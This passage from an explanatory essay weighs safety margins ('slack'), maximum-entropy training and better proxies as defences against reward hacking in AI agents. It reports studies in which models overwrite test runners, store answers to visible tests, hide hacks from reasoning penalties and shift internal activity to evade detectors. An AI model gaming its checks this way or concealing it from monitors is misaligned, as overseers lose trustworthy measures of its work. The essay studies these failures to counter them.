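The necessary margin depends on how well the agent can correct its mistakes. Suppose a robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from people and may drift by up to 5 centimetres in each step. If it follows a ten-step plan without corrections, it could drift by 50 centimetres, so the plan must keep it a metre away. If it halves its accumulated drift before each new disturbance, the total can never exceed 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, or 10 centimetres, so a planned distance of 60 centimetres is enough. In a narrow corridor, the larger margin might leave the robot with no permissible plan, which would expose it to the pressures of an unreachable target. Better correction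 can therefore be a good substitute for a wider margin.

### Keeping several good actions in use

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning builds in a different kind of margin, by rewarding an agent for not always doing the same thing. The agent maximizes

expected total of (reward + α × entropy).

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices among the available actions, and α sets its weight in the objective. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the action's reward. This is also the best KL-penalized policy when the reference model makes every action equally likely.

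Suppose a robot can push an object to its goal by three routes, which earn rewards of 10, 9.5 and 9. After training, somebody puts an obstacle on the best route, which reduces that route's reward to 0.

| α | Best route | Second route | Third route | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.1 |
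| 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 9.5 | 5.9 |

A small α gives almost no protection, while a larger one lowers the reward only slightly here because all three routes are good. If the other two routes were worth 2, using them often would lower the reward a lot. A robot that could see the obstacle and choose another route would do better than any policy in the table.

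Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, tested this on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the most harmful way to move the hole after training. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost always when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both failed at larger ones. In another test, they moved the object partway through a pushing task, and only the policy with the largest α worked under the bigger disturbances.

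In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy varied little near penalized areas and more in the open, so it often got around a new obstacle. Adding random noise to an ordinary policy could also get the agent around the obstacle, but the agent then wandered into the penalized areas.

Eysenbach and Levine also proved a guarantee for changes in how the environment responds to actions. It applies if the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about. For a task with T steps and positive rewards r, this is

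(1/T) × log r + entropy of the next situation.

Taking the logarithm of the original reward makes very low rewards especially bad, and the added entropy term favours actions with less predictable results. Maximum-entropy training on this modified reward maximizes a lower bound on the worst return over a set of changed environments. The set is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a higher α, the weight on that entropy, gives more protection.

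The guarantee does not cover an agent that trains directly on the reward the designer cares about. Calculating the entropy of the next situation requires a good model of the environment, unless the environment's randomness is the same everywhere. The changes the guarantee covers differ from those engineers usually study, and Eysenbach and Levine could not say whether it extends to the usual ones. Their experiments used small robot tasks, which provide little evidence about how a language-model agent would cope with unfamiliar software.

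### Does a margin also reduce gaming?

Some exploits work only under precise conditions, and training for robustness can make these less attractive. Carey's pinball player, for example, could trap the ball between two bumpers. Suppose this scores 1,000 points on the standard table but only 100 if somebody moves a bumper slightly, while honest play scores 300 either way. A policy trained for the worst case would play honestly. But exploits can also be reliable. Pushing toys under the sofa works as well on a wet floor as on a dry one, so a tidying robot trained on many kinds of floor would learn to hide toys more dependably.

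A margin can also cover errors in the reward. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, connects the worst-case method to tasks with uncertain rewards. The designer lists reward functions that might be correct, and the agent maximizes its return under the worst of them. This helps protect against an exploit only if at least one reward function on the list gives that exploit a low value.

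Maximum-entropy training provides some of this protection without a list. Eysenbach and Levine prove that its objective equals the worst-case return over a particular set of rewards. In one of their examples, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and with α = 1 the agent picks the better one 73 percent of the time. Suppose an adversary can change both rewards, provided that the average of e^(reduction) over the two actions is at most 1. The maximum-entropy agent is then guaranteed an expected reward of 1.62, compared with 1.31 for an agent that always picks the first action and 1.5 for one that chooses evenly. But this adversary can reduce a reward by at most 0.69, so the guarantee would not cover an exploit that scores 3 and is worth nothing.

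*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any chosen set of reward errors, some reward would make maximum-entropy training robust to them. But the designer must first solve the robust optimization problem to find that reward.

Spreading choices widely can even increase gaming. In the earlier KL example, where an exploit scored 3, a useful answer 1 and a useless answer 0, a KL penalty with β = 1 kept exploits to 1.5 percent of answers. An entropy bonus with α = 1 does not keep the policy close to a starting model, so if each kind of answer is a single action, the best policy uses the exploit 84 percent of the time. If there is one honest way to earn the top score and 1,000 ways to cheat, all with equal rewards, maximum-entropy training produces a policy that chooses the honest way only one time in 1,001. A quantilizer with a good base distribution avoids this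 problem.

Unlike disturbances, proxy errors also tend to grow as training selects for overrated answers. A floor gets wet whatever the robot has learned, so the designer can measure how slippery it becomes and set the margin to match. But suppose a harmlessness score is usually wrong by less than 2 points, and the designer raises the pass mark by 2 to be safe. If training finds answers that the evaluator overrates by 10 points, they can pass with a true score 8 points below the original pass mark.

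## Measuring the effect and the cost of slack

If an evaluator overrates an answer by 10 points, its score won't show that the safety margin has failed. To judge whether slack works, a designer needs a second measure that isn't used in training, and has to compare the system with versions that have less slack or none.

### Setting up the test

The second measure stands in for true value. It could be a set of hidden tests, expert review of a random sample, or a "gold" reward model like OpenAI's. It should differ in kind from the proxy, because more tests written the same way may have the same gaps.

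Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide a good model for such a test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model on tasks with known loopholes. In the coding task, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They measured how well it had learned to program by evaluating it with the loophole closed. They also trained a comparison group without the loophole, and ran every version ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data.

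A designer could test slack in a similar way:

1. Choose a measure of true value, and keep it out of training and out of decisions about when to stop.
2. Train the system at several levels of slack, including none, and keep everything else the same.
3. Repeat each level with different random seeds.
4. Train another group with a repaired proxy and no slack.
5. Count honest successes and gamed results in each group after equal training, then compare gaming between groups at equal true performance.

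The group with the repaired proxy shows whether slack is needed. If closing the loophole stops the gaming without reducing performance, there is little reason to hold training back.

An agent that has barely learned its task may game its objective less only because it lacks the skill to find exploits, so agents trained with and without slack need to be compared at equal performance. In ImpossibleBench, for example, more capable models generally cheated more. The designer can save copies of the agent without slack during training and choose one that was as good at honest work as the agent with slack. Stopping training early is itself a simple form of slack, so this comparison also shows whether a more elaborate form works better.

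Repeated runs matter because gaming can take over early in one run and late in another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and defined the onset of hacking as the point when at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. The onset varied between runs with identical settings, and a model that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner. When they used five runs to estimate the typical onset in five others, they were off by about 24 percent on average.

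Deng and colleagues kept hacking from taking over for almost twice as long by changing only the order and schedule of the training problems. If a form of slack caused the same delay, it would seem to prevent hacking entirely in a test that ended too soon.

Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 hours on one type of graphics processor, or 28 hours each. At that rate, four groups of ten runs would take about 1,100 hours, which is practical for small models but not for the largest. They also built a simulator from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it predicted the typical onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within about 11 percent. Runs on small models may therefore help a designer decide which levels of slack to try on a larger one.

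### An illustrative result

Suppose a company trains coding agents to pass visible tests, with ten agents at each level of slack. It then checks 500 tasks from each run by using hidden tests and reviewing the agent's actions. The figures below are invented, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Training | Honest successes | Gamed results | Passes on its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slack | 60% (55–65) | 20% (10–30) | 80% |
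| Moderate slack | 56% (52–60) | 8% (4–12) | 64% |
| Heavy slack | 44% (40–48) | 2% (1–3) | 46% |
| Repaired tests, no slack | 59% (55–63) | 1% (0–2) | 60% |

The intervals reflect how much the ten runs differ. If the company treated the 5,000 answers in each group as independent, the margin of error on the 20 percent figure would shrink from 10 points to about 1. That margin would be too small, because answers from the same run share whatever habits the model learned in that run.

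Moderate slack cut gaming by 12 points, with an interval of about 2 to 22, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. Honest success also fell by 4 points, but the interval for that drop runs from −2 to 10, so ten runs are too few to tell whether moderate slack lowers honest success.

The company then looks at copies of the agents trained without slack, saved during training. When their honest success rate was 56 percent, they gamed 12 percent of tasks, compared with 8 percent for agents trained with moderate slack. When it was 44 percent, they gamed 3 percent, compared with 2 percent for agents trained with heavy slack. Moderate slack therefore reduced gaming more than stopping training early would have, but heavy slack did little better than stopping early.

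### What a gamed result costs

The best level of slack depends on how much harm a gamed result does. Let an honest success be worth 1, an honest failure 0, and a gamed result −c. The average value of a task is then

honest success rate − c × gaming rate.

| Cost of a gamed result (c) | No slack | Moderate slack | Heavy slack | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
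| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Leaving aside the repaired tests, no slack is best if c is below about 0.33, moderate slack is best between 0.33 and 2, and heavy slack is best above 2. A low c might suit a prototype that a programmer will check anyway, and a high c might suit software that controls medical equipment. The boundaries are also uncertain. If moderate slack actually lowered honest success by 10 points instead of 4, it would be worth using only when c was above 0.83.

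An average success rate can also hide the loss of rare, very good solutions, which come from the same kind of search that finds exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. They also describe algorithms that proposed physics experiments which researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

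Slack can cause a system to miss excellent but unusual solutions. A quantilizer, for example, rarely picks a drug design that few chemists would think of. Where one excellent result can matter more than a hundred ordinary ones, the designer should compare both the average result and the best result achieved without gaming the objective at each level of slack.

### When visible gaming falls

All these calculations depend on finding the gamed results. Models often describe a shortcut in their written reasoning before taking it, but a search of that reasoning can miss cases, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

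Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related wording fell by 61 percent during training, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

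If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage, which also describes a similar run in which the reasoning was now hidden from the penalty. In that run the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the concealment.

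Slack that lowers the reward for suspicious-looking answers can produce the same illusion. The final answers can mislead as well. When Wong and colleagues penalized hacks that an AI judge detected, the remaining hacks looked more legitimate. The share with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 percent.

A detector can instead look for signs of hacking in a model's internal activity, as in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). This doesn't rely on what the model writes, but the detector may stop working if developers also use it in training. When Wong and colleagues penalized answers that such a detector flagged, the model first learned kinds of hacks that the detector already missed. Later, the model's internal activity changed in ways that lowered the detector's scores. A detector used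 to measure the effect of slack should therefore not influence the reward.

### What the 2026 benchmarks detect

Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure reward hacking in AI agents, but they differ in whether they count attempts, successful exploits or misleading scores. A designer who uses one to test slack needs to know which of these it counts.

Some researchers plant shortcuts in tasks and check whether agents use them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this with machine-learning tasks, and its AI judges classified 57.1 percent of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 16.3 to 82.5 percent depending on the kind of task. The lowest rate was partly due to the judges' instructions, which did not count reading the test answers as hacking in itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on judges by planting hacks that software can detect. But an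 agent could use an exploit that nobody planted and still get a clean result.

Other studies look for attempted exploits even where none can succeed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, after removing later versions of the code and blocking the network. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Counting only successful exploits would have missed this behavior. The results show what a model is inclined to do, but not how often it would succeed in a less secure setting.

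*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden ones combine them. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests. However, an honest agent will also show a gap if its features work individually but not together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which may reflect lack of skill as much as gaming. If slack makes an agent less capable, the gap could widen even as deliberate exploits become rarer.

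*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records separately whether an agent solved the task and whether it used an exploit. For example, an agent that copies the right answer from a file meant for the grader counts as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked runs by hand and found 3 false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs. The detection rules may still miss new kinds of exploit, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

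Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks then cheated 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the time. Those increases could be due to chance, but all 13 models in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, cheated more on the harder tasks. Gui's models also made most of their attempts to cheat on the hardest problems. A level of slack that eliminates gaming on easy tasks may therefore fail on hard ones.

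A designer who wants to know how far gaming has inflated a score can remove the shortcut and run the task again. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call the difference between the two scores the "Mislead gap". In the coding example, the gap without slack is 80 − 60, or 20 percentage points. Shao and colleagues checked 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks to see whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether using it affected the score. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score, although opening it may still worry a designer.

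Benchmark results may not carry over to real use. The paper *why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. If a test makes close supervision seem likely, an agent may behave better in the test than it does once deployed.

### How slack wears away

Slack that works in a test may not stay in use, because its drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. In the coding example, the agent without slack passes 80 percent of its visible tests and the one with moderate slack passes 64 percent. A customer comparing these scores would see a 16-point disadvantage for slack, although the agents' rates of honest success differ by only 4 points. Gamed results count in favour of the agent without slack until somebody discovers them.

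A company that adds slack when its competitors don't may therefore lose customers to them, and its engineers will be under pressure to reduce the slack. Many developers have already dropped the KL penalty when training models on checkable answers. Customers could relieve some of this pressure by comparing products on hidden tests. In the example, hidden tests would shrink the disadvantage of moderate slack to 4 points and show how often each agent cheats.

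Users can also undo slack without meaning to. Suppose an agent with heavy slack never solves a certain task honestly but games it on 2 percent of attempts. A user who tries once will usually get an honest failure. But if the user's software keeps trying until the visible tests pass, the chance of ending with a gamed result within 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent.

Software that retries a model until it gets a passing score searches as a maximizer would, even though the model itself has not changed. Quantilizers that choose repeatedly have a similar problem, and a loop that discards every failure makes it worse. A limit on attempts would help if the developer could enforce it, but a user can often get around the limit by starting a new session or calling a second model.

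Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of software that run coding agents in loops. With OpenAI's Codex, the gap between visible and hidden scores was largest when the software kept the version with the best visible score. With another coding tool, OpenCode, that method did better than a branching search, so the effect depends on the combination of tool and search method. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in the worst cases it often grew. The designer should therefore test slack with the software customers will use and the number of attempts they are likely to make, and repeat the test whenever the model or the software changes.

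### Slack or a better proxy

Wang and colleagues group the remedies for reward hacking by whether they make the proxy less crude, weaken the optimization, or update the evaluator as the model changes. Slack weakens the optimization, and money and staff time spent on it can't be spent on improving proxies or oversight.

Recent experiments favour improving the proxy where the designer can find its faults. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what agents could read and added checks on intermediate steps. The average rate of exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Few forms of slack remove that much gaming with so little loss of task success. Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their training, and their model still learned to hack when nothing else prevented it.

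Filtering cheating examples out of the data before reinforcement learning can also help. In *Countdown-Code*, this kept hacking near zero and preserved honest performance. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confined what the model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In their experiments, this also prevented hacks that the detector had missed, but they tested only small models and simple detectors.

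The case for slack is strongest where designers cannot find the faults in time. Deng and colleagues point out that closing every loophole becomes harder as training environments grow more complex and realistic. Thaman expects repairs to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. Designers can add slack without knowing what the exploit is. The loss in score can also be small, as in the earlier best-of-n example, where stopping at 100 draws lost only 6 percent of the best score.

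Better oversight is promising but hard to make robust. Wong and colleagues compared real detectors with simulated ones that made random errors. The simulated detectors suppressed hacking at least as well, even when they were right only 70 percent of the time, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. Real detectors make systematic mistakes, and a model under strong optimization pressure is more likely to find them. Slack may therefore help alongside a detector by reducing the gain from fooling it.

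A designer can often repair the known faults first and then ask whether slack is still worthwhile. Suppose that after the company repairs its tests, moderate slack would lower honest success from 59 to 56 percent and gaming from 1 to 0.4 percent. Slack would then be worthwhile only if a gamed result did more than five times as much harm as an honest success did good, whereas before the repair a third as much harm was enough.
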